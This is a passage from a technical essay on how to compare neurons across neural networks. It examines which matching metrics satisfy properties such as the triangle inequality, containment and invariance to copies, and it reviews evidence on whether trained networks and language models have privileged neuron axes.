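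It is less clear how much violations of the triangle inequality matter in practice. They are most likely among similar networks, because $1-r$ is roughly half the square of the angle when the angle is small. If Z lies halfway between X and Y, the dissimilarities X–Z and Z–Y add up to only about half the dissimilarity X–Y. Williams and colleagues clustered the brain regions with a correlation-based dissimilarity and with the corresponding angle, and the two trees were only about 85% similar. But the angle rises whenever $1-r$ does, so both measures rank all pairs in the same order. Nearest-neighbour searches, and clustering methods that use only this order, therefore give the same results with either measure. The trees must differ because the angle makes small distances relatively larger, and the experiment doesn't show which tree is better.

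*Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013) points out that adding a large enough constant to every distance between different items always satisfies the triangle inequality. In the earlier example, adding 0.42 to the dissimilarities of 0.29, 0.29 and 1 gives 0.71, 0.71 and 1.42, which just satisfies it because 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. This does not resolve the conflicts below, because each involves different layers whose distance should be zero, and adding a constant makes that distance positive.

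Estimating a distance can also violate the inequality. Kutomanov estimates the Jaccard distance from compressed activation sets, using random hash functions. The estimates satisfy the inequality on average, but individual estimates can violate it. Violations become less frequent as the number of hash functions grows.

One-to-one matching satisfies the inequality for a simple reason. Let $P$ be the best reordering of Z to fit X, and $Q$ the best reordering of Y to fit Z. Applying both to Y gives some reordering of Y, though perhaps not the best one for X, so

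$$d(X,Y)\le\|X-YQP\|\le\|X-ZP\|+\|ZP-YQP\|=d(X,Z)+d(Z,Y)$$

The last step works because reordering Z and YQ in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. Williams and colleagues prove more generally that minimising a distance over a set of transformations gives a metric if the transformations preserve distances and form a group. A set of transformations forms a group if it contains every combination of its members and a way to undo each of them. Permutations form a group, and so do orthogonal matrices. The assignments in semi-matching don't, because an assignment that sends three neurons to the same partner can't be undone.

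Not everyone agrees that similarity should obey these axioms. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* cites work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who showed that people's similarity judgments are not symmetric. Tversky and Gati later found that these judgments also violate the triangle inequality. Adding a large enough constant to every distance always makes the inequality hold, so their test had to assume that distances add up along a line. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) questions why the distance from cat to wolf should be limited by the sum of the distances from cat to dog and from dog to wolf. A dog resembles a cat because both are pets, and a wolf because both are canines. Similarly, a large layer can share some neurons with layer X and others with layer Y, while X and Y have none in common.

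### A small layer inside a large one

If a large network has all the neurons of a small one plus some others, it has learned everything the small one has. Someone who wants to know whether features recur might therefore count the two as a perfect match:

**Containment.** If Y contains all the neurons of X, then $d(X,Y)=0$.

Together with symmetry and the triangle inequality, this makes all layers identical. Take any X and Y, and let Z contain the neurons of both. Containment gives $d(X,Z)=0$ and $d(Y,Z)=0$. By symmetry $d(Z,Y)=0$, so

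$$d(X,Y)\le d(X,Z)+d(Z,Y)=0$$

Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with layers X and Y of three neurons each and a layer Z of six that combines them. No neuron in X resembles any in Y. The table gives their scores, along with the soft matching distances that follow from $d^2=2-2s$. (They don't centre the tuning curves here, so the scores are cosines, not correlations.)

| Layers | Semi-matching score | Soft matching score | Soft matching distance |
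|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| X to Z | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y to Z | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Semi-matching scores both small layers as identical to Z. Soft matching violates containment, because half of Z's weight has no counterpart in X. Giving up containment lets it satisfy the triangle inequality, but the score then depends on how many other neurons the large layer contains. If Z had 30 neurons, three from X and the rest unrelated, the score would be 0.1, even though every neuron in X would have an exact copy in Z.

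Dropping symmetry also avoids the conflict. Containment then makes the distance from Y to Z zero but allows a positive distance from Z to Y, so the proof fails. However, semi-matching can still violate the triangle inequality. If the distance is one minus the score, it is 0 from X to Z, 0.5 from Z to Y, and 1 from X to Y. All of X's partners are in the half of Z that has no counterpart in Y, while the score from Z to Y averages over both halves.

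Taking the worst neuron instead of the average solves this:

$$h(X\to Y)=\max_i\min_j\|x_i-y_j\|$$

This is the directed Hausdorff distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality because we can go from any neuron in X to its nearest neuron in Z, and from there to the nearest neuron in Y, and neither step is longer than the corresponding maximum. In the example, the distance is 0 from X to Z, 1.41 from Z to Y and 1.41 from X to Y. The distance from X to Y is zero exactly when Y contains all the distinct neurons of X. But a single neuron without a good match determines the result for the whole layer, and trained networks have many such neurons.

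Directional distances that obey the triangle inequality can also be learned from data. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* presents neural networks that do this.

The difference between the two directions can be informative. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a directional score for whole representations, called Cycle-kNN. For each input, it finds the nearest neighbours in Y, then those neighbours' nearest neighbours in X, and checks whether the original input is among them. The score is the share of inputs for which it is. If the score from X to Y is consistently higher than the reverse, the paper takes this as a sign that Y's structure is the more stable frame of reference. Cycle-kNN compares inputs rather than neurons, but one can read the two semi-matching scores in a similar way.

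### Copies of a neuron

A network can split a neuron into two copies without changing its function, which suggests that a metric should ignore copies. It also seems reasonable that one extra neuron among ten thousand should barely change the metric's value.

**Free copies.** Duplicating any neuron in a layer gives a layer at distance 0 from the original.

**Small additions.** Adding one neuron to a layer of at least $n$ neurons gives a layer at distance at most $\varepsilon_n$ from the original, where $\varepsilon_n$ approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

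With symmetry and the triangle inequality, these two properties also make the distance between any two layers X and Y zero. Suppose Y has $m$ neurons. We copy the neurons of X until there are at least $n$ of them, which gives a layer at distance zero from X. We then add the neurons of Y one at a time, which changes the layer by a total distance of at most $m\varepsilon_n$. Finally, we remove the surplus copies, which by symmetry adds no distance. The result is a layer Z that combines X and Y, so $d(X,Z)\le m\varepsilon_n$. We can make $n$ as large as we like, so $d(X,Z)=0$. The same argument starting from Y gives $d(Y,Z)=0$, and therefore $d(X,Y)=0$.

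For example, let layer X contain only $a$ and layer Y only $b$, with $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated. Their soft matching distance is 1.41. A layer with 99 copies of $a$ and one $b$ is at distance 0.14 from X, and a layer with one $a$ and 99 copies of $b$ is at distance 0.14 from Y. If the metric ignored the number of copies, these two large layers would be equivalent, and by the triangle inequality X and Y could be at most 0.28 apart. With 9,999 copies instead of 99, the limit drops to 0.028.

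Soft matching avoids this outcome because copying neurons leaves the distance unchanged only if we copy every neuron the same number of times. For example, the distance between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,a,b\}$ is 0.58. We can instead require that copies never change the distance, and give up the requirement that adding a few neurons to a large layer changes it only slightly. The ordinary Hausdorff distance, the larger of the two directed distances, is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and ignores copies, but one unusual neuron can raise it from 0 to its maximum, however large the layer.

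Merging duplicates before matching, as Kutomanov does, also gives up the property that a small addition changes the distance only slightly. A layer with a million copies of $a$ then counts as a single neuron, so adding one $b$ is a big change. If only exact copies are merged, a tiny change in one neuron can also change the distance sharply. For example, if we merge duplicates and then use soft matching, the distance between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,a,b\}$ is 0, but if we alter the second $a$ slightly, it no longer counts as a copy and the distance jumps to about 0.58. Neurons in trained networks are rarely exact duplicates, so in practice the result depends on how similar two neurons must be before we merge them. In Kutomanov's method, it also depends on the sample of inputs.

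Copies of neurons also affect measures that don't pair neurons. Linear CKA between the two 100-neuron layers above is only 0.02, because every copy contributes to the similarities between inputs. Yet with suitable outgoing weights, the two networks could compute exactly the same function.

### Ignoring part of each layer

The intuition behind partial soft matching corresponds to this property:

**Free leftovers.** If a share $s<1$ of each layer's neurons have exact counterparts in the other layer, then $d(X,Y)=0$.

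Partial soft matching can violate the triangle inequality. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be uncorrelated neurons, and suppose half of each layer is matched ($s=1/2$). The layers $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are at distance 0 because they share $b$, and $\{b,c\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ are at distance 0 because they share $c$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ would also have to be 0. But these layers share no neurons, and with squared distance as the cost, the distance between them is 1 after taking the root.

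All these layers have the same size, so the problem isn't that one layer contains another. Choosing a larger $s$ doesn't help. With $s=0.9$ and layers of ten neurons, replacing one neuron gives a layer at distance zero, and ten such replacements can turn any layer into any other. For $s=0.99$, the same argument needs layers of 100 neurons. The argument doesn't assume symmetry, so it also applies to directional measures. Such a chain could arise when comparing snapshots of a network during training. If each snapshot shares 90% of its neurons with the next, the distance between consecutive snapshots is always zero, even if the first and last share no neurons.

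The solution is to charge for unmatched neurons instead of ignoring a fixed share of them. *Sliced Optimal Partial Transport* (2022) studies a form of partial transport with a price $\lambda$ for every unit of unmatched weight in either layer:

$$d(X,Y)^2=\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\|x_i-y_j\|^2+\lambda(u_X+u_Y)$$

Here $u_X$ and $u_Y$ are the weights that the plan $T$ leaves unmatched. The paper proves that this distance is a metric for every $\lambda>0$. When both layers have a total weight of 1, leaving one unit unmatched in each layer adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, so the optimal plan never matches units whose squared distance exceeds $2\lambda$. The problem is then the same as soft matching with every squared distance capped at $2\lambda$. Capping a distance preserves the triangle inequality, so the proof for soft matching still applies.

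With $\lambda=1/2$, the two neighbouring pairs in the chain are at distance 0.71 and the ends are at distance 1. Since the squared distance between two tuning curves is $2-2r$, matching them lowers the overall distance only if their correlation $r$ is above $1-\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda=1/2$ therefore sets a minimum correlation of 0.5, which is easier to justify than deciding in advance what share of the neurons should match.

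Raghvendra and colleagues argue that a metric with a similar cap remains sensitive to outliers. With $\lambda=1/2$, this metric reacts to a small share of unmatched weight as strongly as the 2-Wasserstein distance did in the earlier example with 1% outliers.

The theorem also covers layers with different total weights, so we could give every neuron a weight of 1 regardless of the size of its layer. If Z then contains X and some unrelated neurons, the squared distance is still positive, but it equals $\lambda$ times the number of extra neurons, whatever their share of Z.

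The same conflict appears in a related field. Gromov–Wasserstein distances match the points of two datasets by comparing the distances within each dataset, so they could match neurons even if the two networks had seen different inputs. *Metric properties of partial and robust Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (Chhoa, Ivanitskiy et al., 2024) shows exactly how a partial version fails the triangle inequality and the requirement that only equivalent objects have distance 0. It also proposes a robust version for data with outliers.

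### Mixing a few neurons

In the simplest few-to-one mapping that isn't a pairing, two neurons in one network are a rotation of two neurons in the other:

**Free mixing of pairs.** Replacing neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $\cos\theta\,x_1+\sin\theta\,x_2$ and $-\sin\theta\,x_1+\cos\theta\,x_2$ gives a layer at distance 0 from the original.

Every rotation of $N$ axes is a product of at most $N(N-1)/2$ rotations that each turn only two axes, which is a standard result in linear algebra. If a measure assigns zero distance to each of these two-axis rotations, the triangle inequality implies that it also assigns zero distance to the whole rotation. The measure is then rotation-invariant. It can still distinguish some layers, but it cannot distinguish a neuron that depends on two others from one that depends on thousands.

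Repeatedly mixing neurons in pairs can quickly combine many of them. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are uncorrelated neurons, mixing pairs gives $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(c+d)/\sqrt2$, and mixing these two gives $(a+b+c+d)/2$. Each round doubles the number of original neurons in a mixture, so after ten rounds every neuron in a layer of 1,024 can be an equal mix of all the original neurons.

Mixtures of at most two neurons don't form the group that the result by Williams and colleagues requires, because combining two such mixtures can give a mixture of four. Groups between the permutations and the full set of rotations exist when the architecture treats some axes differently. For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues define a metric that allows rotations of the channels but only shifts of the image positions. But when neurons are interchangeable, allowing free rotations of one pair means allowing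 them for every pair.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the rule Dravid and colleagues used, has a similar problem. If we rotate two uncorrelated neurons by 30°, each neuron and its rotated version are still each other's best match, so both neurons are matched. Rotating the new pair by another 30° again leaves both matched to their previous versions. But between the original neurons and those rotated by the full 60°, only one mutual pair remains. One minus the share of matched neurons is therefore 0 for each step but 0.5 for both together, which violates the triangle inequality.

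One response is to add a small penalty $\delta$ for each rotation of a pair of neurons. We could define the distance between two layers of equal size as the smallest sum, over all sequences of pair rotations in one layer, of the total penalty and the remaining distance to the other layer. Reordering neurons adds no penalty. This distance is symmetric because we can reverse every rotation with the same penalty, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because we can join two sequences of rotations end to end.

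For a layer of 1,024 neurons, the number of rotations depends on the kind of mixing:

| Change to the layer | Rotations of pairs |
|---|---|
| Mix each neuron with one other | 512 |
| Mix all neurons equally, in ten rounds | 5,120 |
| Apply a typical random rotation | 523,776 |

Such a distance would separate sparse mixing from a random rotation very clearly. It would separate sparse mixing from the equal mixture much less well, because the distance for the equal mixture is at most ten times as large, even though each neuron depends on 1,024 others instead of two. Finding the minimizing sequence also looks difficult, and the value of $\delta$ would need its own justification.

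A different response is to forbid negative weights in both directions, which is much stricter than it sounds. Suppose X and Y each have $N$ linearly independent neurons (none is a weighted sum of the others in its layer), and each layer can reproduce the other exactly using only non-negative weights. When Y reproduces $x_1$, none of the neurons it uses can contain part of another neuron in X, such as $x_2$, because without subtraction nothing could cancel that part. So Y must contain a multiple of $x_1$, and by the same argument a multiple of every other neuron in X. These multiples account for all $N$ neurons in Y, so none of Y's neurons can be a mixture of neurons in X.

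If each layer must be recoverable from the other without subtraction, the neurons can only be reordered and rescaled. The requirement therefore leads back to one-to-one matching, even though it doesn't limit how many neurons a sum can include. For example, $\{a,b\}$ can produce $\{(a+b)/\sqrt2,\;b\}$ without subtraction, but recovering $a$ from the second layer requires subtracting $b$.

Without the assumption of independence, a comparison using non-negative weights does not penalise redundant mixtures, because layers such as $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,(a+b)/\sqrt2\}$ can reproduce each other. Centring can cause a more serious problem. Three centred tuning curves at angles of 120° in a plane add up to zero, and non-negative sums of them can produce any other tuning curve in that plane, so the layer can reproduce any rotation of itself. Raw ReLU activations can't cancel in this way because they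 are never negative. It therefore makes sense to apply the sign constraint to uncentred activations and to fit them without a constant term.

### What published theory covers

There seems to be no published general theorem on which combinations of properties a neuron-matching measure can have, though several recent results cover parts of the question. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes even the choice among measures such as CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance as still open after a decade, because there is no external standard for a good score.

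*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) orders similarity criteria by strength to explain why four studies disagree about whether large vision and language models converge on the same representation. Each criterion compares two models on one kind of relation between inputs, such as which inputs are nearest neighbours, and the models meet it if they agree closely enough. Criterion A is stronger than criterion B if every pair of models that meets A also meets B.

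Agreement on all distances between inputs is the strongest form of agreement in the ordering. Agreement on the ranking of those distances is weaker, and below it the ordering splits into two branches. One contains agreement on the sets of nearest neighbours, and the other contains agreement on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Two models can agree on either of these without agreeing on the other.

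This ordering includes no neuron-matching rule. All its criteria are computed from the inner products between inputs, which don't change when we rotate the neuron axes. The layers $\{a,b\}$ and $\{(a+b)/\sqrt2,\,(a-b)/\sqrt2\}$ have identical inner products, so they pass every criterion, yet their one-to-one score is 0.71.

We can work out a similar ordering for neuron matching by asking what perfect agreement under one rule implies for another. With centred tuning curves of unit length:

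- A soft matching distance of 0 means that both layers have the same neurons in the same proportions. It implies perfect semi-matching in both directions and a linear CKA of 1.
- Either of these implies that linear regression predicts each layer perfectly from the other.
- Perfect semi-matching doesn't imply a high CKA. The layers with 99 copies of $a$ or of $b$ have semi-matching scores of 1 and a CKA of 0.02.
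- A CKA of 1 doesn't imply perfect semi-matching. The two layers in the previous paragraph have a CKA of 1 and semi-matching scores of 0.71.

Two branches again lie between the strictest and the loosest matching rule. One ignores how often each neuron occurs, and the other ignores which axes carry the information.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, ask when loose agreement forces strict agreement. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's values before the nonlinearity into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match except for order and scale. Duplicate neurons count as one. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the neurons that the task uses must match at the earlier layer. If the task requires at least $m$ such neurons and the layer has $N$, at least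 a fraction $m/N$ of its neurons must match.

The argument relies on the nonlinearity. In a ReLU network, the next layer's response has a kink wherever one of the current neurons switches on. If one network has neurons $a$ and $b$, the kinks lie where $a=0$ and $b=0$. If the other network has a neuron $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ instead, its next layer's response has a kink where $a+b=0$, and no linear map between the next layers can remove it.

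Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of metric matters little for hard tasks. The theorem supports this only if most neurons are necessary. In a layer with ten times as many neurons as the task requires, the theorem guarantees a match for 10% of them. It also doesn't remove the conflicts above, since it is about which networks can solve a task rather than which properties a measure can combine.

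*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) suggests that a measure should ignore exactly those transformations of a representation that leave the model's likelihood, the probability it gives to the data, unchanged. If we apply this principle to splitting neurons, the measure should ignore copies, and by the proof above we would have to accept that one additional neuron can matter a great deal even in a very large layer. The paper describes its work as a first step toward a theory. Its main theorem shows that two models can have nearly the same output probabilities and still have dissimilar representations.

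### Which rules have which properties

The table applies the properties exactly as stated above. For rules that only produce a score, the distance is one minus the score. Directional rules run from X to Y, and few-to-one mapping predicts X from Y. A dash means the property involves layers of different sizes, which the rule can't compare.

| Rule | Symmetry | Triangle inequality | Containment | Free copies | Small additions | Free leftovers | Free mixing of pairs |
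|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No | No |
| Semi-matching | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Directed Hausdorff distance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hausdorff distance, larger direction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, share of smaller layer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Below 45° |
| Few-to-one mapping | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
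| Soft matching | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Partial soft matching, fixed $s$ | Yes | No | If $s$ is low enough | If $s$ is low enough | Yes | Yes | If $s$ is low enough |
| Partial matching with a price $\lambda$ | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metric by Raghvendra and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

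## Whether a rotation of the neuron axes should count as a difference

Procrustes distance and one-to-one matching are both symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, so we can't use these requirements to choose between them. But if we rotate a layer's neuron axes, the Procrustes distance between the old and new versions is zero, while one-to-one matching generally gives a nonzero distance.

### The argument for ignoring rotations

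Khosla and Williams trace the usual case for ignoring rotations to Kornblith and colleagues. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A layer's activations affect the rest of the network only through the next layer's weights.
2. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix, the next layer can multiply its weights by the inverse, and the output stays the same.
3. The layer could therefore have used other axes equally well, so its actual axes are arbitrary.
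4. A metric should ignore whatever is arbitrary.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearity. For any rotation $Q$,

$$f(x)=W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{\top})(QW_1)x$$

The first layer's activations are $W_1x$ in one version and $QW_1x$ in the other, but the outputs are always the same.

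The argument would also require a metric to ignore stretching, because step 2 works for every invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions far more than others. Kornblith and colleagues show that a metric that ignores all invertible transformations can't measure meaningful similarity between layers with more neurons than inputs. The problem already appears with 100 inputs and 100 neurons in each layer. If the activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ are invertible, then $Y=X(X^{-1}Y)$, so the invertible matrix $X^{-1}Y$ turns $X$ into $Y$, and the metric has to treat any two such layers as identical.

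We therefore need a separate reason to ignore rotations but not stretching, and training offers one. Suppose the next layer starts with independent, normally distributed weights of equal variance and learns by plain gradient descent. If we rotate its inputs, the distribution of its starting weights looks the same from the new axes, and every update rotates along with the inputs. Training is then just as likely to reach any given function as before. Stretching an axis, by contrast, speeds up learning along it. (This reason doesn't hold for Adam, a common optimiser that scales the update of each weight separately.)

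Step 3 has a different problem because most layers have a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU. The next layer can still undo a rotation that we apply after the ReLU, but the original layer could not have produced the rotated activations, because a rotation generally makes some of them negative. To give the layer axes that it could have learned, we have to rotate its values before the ReLU.

Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) on one input and (2, −2) on another. ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0). If we first rotate the values clockwise by 45°, they become (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). Every later layer then gives the same output for both inputs. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities may favour certain axes because they act on each neuron separately.

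### The changes that a ReLU layer allows

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculate which changes of axes an architecture allows, and call the set of these changes its intertwiner group. An invertible matrix $A$ belongs to the group of a nonlinearity $\sigma$ if there is an invertible matrix $B$ with

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

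The layer's own weights and biases can then absorb $A$, and the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse of $B$, so the network's function stays the same.

For ReLU, we can find the group by trying three kinds of $z$. Let $e_j$ be the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.

- $z=-e_j$ gives $\text{ReLU}(-Ae_j)=0$, so column $j$ of $A$ has no negative entries. This holds for every column.
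- $z=e_j$ gives $Be_j=\text{ReLU}(Ae_j)=Ae_j$, so $B=A$.
- $z=e_j-e_k$ gives $\text{ReLU}(A_{ij}-A_{ik})=A_{ij}$ for every row $i$. If both entries were positive, the left side would be smaller than the right, so each row has at most one nonzero entry.

Since $A$ is invertible, every row and every column must contain exactly one positive entry. A ReLU layer therefore lets us reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number, but not mix them. Other nonlinearities allow different changes:

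| Nonlinearity | Changes allowed |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons |
| tanh | Reordering and flipping signs |
| Softplus | Reordering |

One-to-one matching by correlation ignores both of the changes that ReLU allows, which are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant. Matching by Euclidean distance between raw tuning curves is affected by the second change. For example, tripling the tuning curve (0, 1, 0, 2) leaves its correlation with the original at 1 but puts it at a distance of 4.47.

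Linear CKA has the wrong invariances for ReLU layers. Let $a$ and $b$ again be uncorrelated tuning curves of unit length. The CKA between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{3a,b\}$ is 0.78, even though the next layer's weights can compensate for the factor of 3. The CKA between $\{a,b\}$ and its rotation by 45° is 1, even though this rotation is not a symmetry of ReLU.

We could standardise each neuron before calculating CKA, which removes the factor of 3, but the result would then depend on rotations of the raw activations. For example, if we rotate $\{3a,b\}$ by 45° and standardise the neurons of both versions, the CKA between them is 0.78. No useful metric can be invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons. Every invertible matrix is a product of a rotation or reflection, a positive rescaling of the axes, and another rotation or reflection (its singular value decomposition). A metric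 that is invariant to all of these is therefore invariant to every invertible matrix, and so has the problem that Kornblith and colleagues identified.

### From a symmetry to a requirement

According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Godfrey and colleagues argue that representations should count as equivalent if a member of the intertwiner group turns one into the other. Metrics should then ignore transformations by that group.

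But a symmetry only shows that two versions of a network compute the same function. The order of neurons carries no further information, so there is no reason to keep it, but their scale might carry some. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. A ReLU neuron without a bias has the same effect whether its incoming and outgoing weights are 2 and 2 or 8 and 0.5, but the penalty is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second. Training therefore favours the balanced version, and someone comparing training methods could have good reason to use a metric that detects the difference.

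A metric also doesn't have to count every change that isn't a symmetry as a difference. A rotation of ReLU activations isn't a symmetry, but someone who wants to know what a linear classifier could extract from a layer should ignore the rotation, because the classifier's weights can compensate for it.

A symmetry also doesn't determine which of several equivalent solutions training tends to produce. In a transformer, each attention or MLP block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of this vector separately, so the architecture gives little reason to expect special axes there. Training could still favour some axes, and a metric that ignores rotations could not detect this.

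### Rotating one network and matching again

Whether independently trained networks share axes is an empirical question. Khosla and Williams test it by rotating one network gradually and matching it to another at each step. They draw a random rotation $Q$ and apply fractional powers of it. Any rotation turns the space by certain angles in separate planes, and $Q^{\alpha}$ turns it by $\alpha$ times those angles, so $\alpha=0$ leaves the axes alone and $\alpha=1$ applies the full rotation. The quantity of interest is the soft matching score

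$$s(XQ^{\alpha},Y)$$

If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the score should not depend systematically on $\alpha$.

In the experiments, the score fell steadily as $\alpha$ grew. This happened between two ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different seeds, in both early and late convolutional layers. It also happened between ResNet20 and another architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. These networks therefore have privileged axes in the sense that their neurons line up better than chance. The test doesn't show how well they line up, because a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would support the same conclusion as a fall from 0.9 to 0.3.

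A few excellent pairs could also be enough to produce the result. Kapoor and colleagues examined this by applying partial soft matching to their pair of ResNet-18 classifiers. They randomly rotated one network and varied the matched fraction. Rotation lowered the score at every fraction and in every convolutional layer, even when they matched only the best pairs. This shows that the best-matched neurons have privileged axes. The result is weaker evidence about the other neurons, because every larger fraction still includes the good pairs. One could test whether the poorly matched neurons also share axes by removing the well-matched ones and rotating only the rest.

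Khosla and others (2026) extended the test to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found privileged axes in vision and hearing networks and in the sensory areas of the brain, according to the summary by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

### Axes that matter but may not recur

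Brown and colleagues were more sceptical, and took their results as evidence against convergence on a single set of neurons. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, in versions up to 32 times the standard width, and matched their neurons one-to-one. If wider networks converged on the same neurons, the match should improve with width, but it stayed nearly constant and well below perfect. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

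This doesn't contradict the rotation test. Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones, whereas the rotation test compares a trained network's neurons with other axes for the same activations. Untrained networks can match well because many of their neurons respond to the same thing, such as overall brightness, and rotated axes would then match well too. Suppose untrained networks score 0.6 before and after rotation, while trained networks score 0.4 before and 0.3 after. Training would then have lowered the match and also created privileged axes.

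Their other experiment supports the view that axes matter. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all later ones. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained weights, and it rose more for later layers.

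The results fit together if a network needs good axes but many sets of axes are good enough. Random weights in the early layers may determine which set it ends up with. Brown and colleagues tested whether sharing early layers leads to shared axes. They copied the first blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the neurons in later layers match much better, both in ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and in vision transformers.

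### Partly privileged axes in language models

De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers and three are Mamba models. All measurements come from the residual stream, where the case that the axes are arbitrary is strongest.

They recorded each model's activations on 627 sentences and used semi-matching to match each neuron in a target to a neuron in the model, ignoring the correlation's sign. They chose the matches using some of the sentences and calculated the score on others, so that chance correlations would not inflate it. They then repeated the procedure after random rotations of the model's axes.

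The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons. A second Pythia-160M with a different seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for models from other families.

They also used two other kinds of target. One was brain scans of people reading the same sentences, limited to reliable voxels in regions that process language. The other was linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly people associate a word with each sense. The original axes did better on average for every target:

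| Target | Average gain over random rotations | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct categories, such as insects for caterpillars | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
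| Ratings for the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

A match with other models shows that axes recur, whether or not anyone can say what they represent, while a match with a linguistic feature shows that an axis has recognisable content, even if it occurs in only one model.

De Varda and colleagues then searched for the best possible rotation by gradient descent and tested it on held-out data. It beat the original axes for every model and every target. With all the voxels in the language regions, for example, the average correlations for the two sets of sentences were:

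| Sentences | Random rotation | Original axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

Here the original axes get about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. The remaining gap is larger for the linguistic features and for other models. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic tasks did about as well as separate ones, so the gap doesn't arise because each feature needs its own rotation. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" and note that in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain, the original axes are much closer to the best rotation.

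The original axes also make linguistic features easier to read from a few neurons. De Varda and colleagues fitted linear predictors of these features and found that, in every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer neurons with the original axes than with rotated ones.

Training produces most of this effect of the axes on matching. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the neuron axes' average advantage over random rotations was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps. In the larger models, the overall match rose early, fell sharply and partly recovered, while the advantage grew slowly throughout. This is good evidence that how well networks match can change independently of how privileged their axes are, as the comparison with Brown and colleagues' results requires.

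De Varda and colleagues suspect that Adam is one cause, because it treats each weight separately. The preferred axes of the MLP neurons might also carry over to the residual coordinates they feed into. The team tested neither explanation. Their matching rule also lets many target neurons share a partner, so a few unusual coordinates could account for much of the small gain. Repeating the test with one-to-one or soft matching would show how widely the gain is spread across coordinates.

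### Tasks that force axes to agree

The theorem by Yamins and Nayebi could explain why the same axes recur across networks. It shows that if two networks are linearly related at two adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match. The theorem only covers neurons that the task uses. With ReLU, a neuron counts as used if it is active on some inputs and inactive on others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

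The condition is necessary because ReLU does not change a neuron that is positive on every input. If two neurons are always positive, we can rotate them slightly without making either negative, and the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. So the argument for rotation invariance is correct for these two neurons on the actual data.

The guaranteed share of matched neurons is still $m/N$, but $m$ now depends on the loss $\varepsilon$ that the network has to reach. Here $m(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of neurons in the layer that a network of the given architecture can use and still bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$. When the linear relations are only approximate, the guaranteed share falls with the square of the error.

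The theorem takes the linear relations as given. A second group of results, the zippering theorems, requires one only at a final layer and derives the matches in earlier layers, working backwards one layer at a time. These theorems need stronger assumptions:

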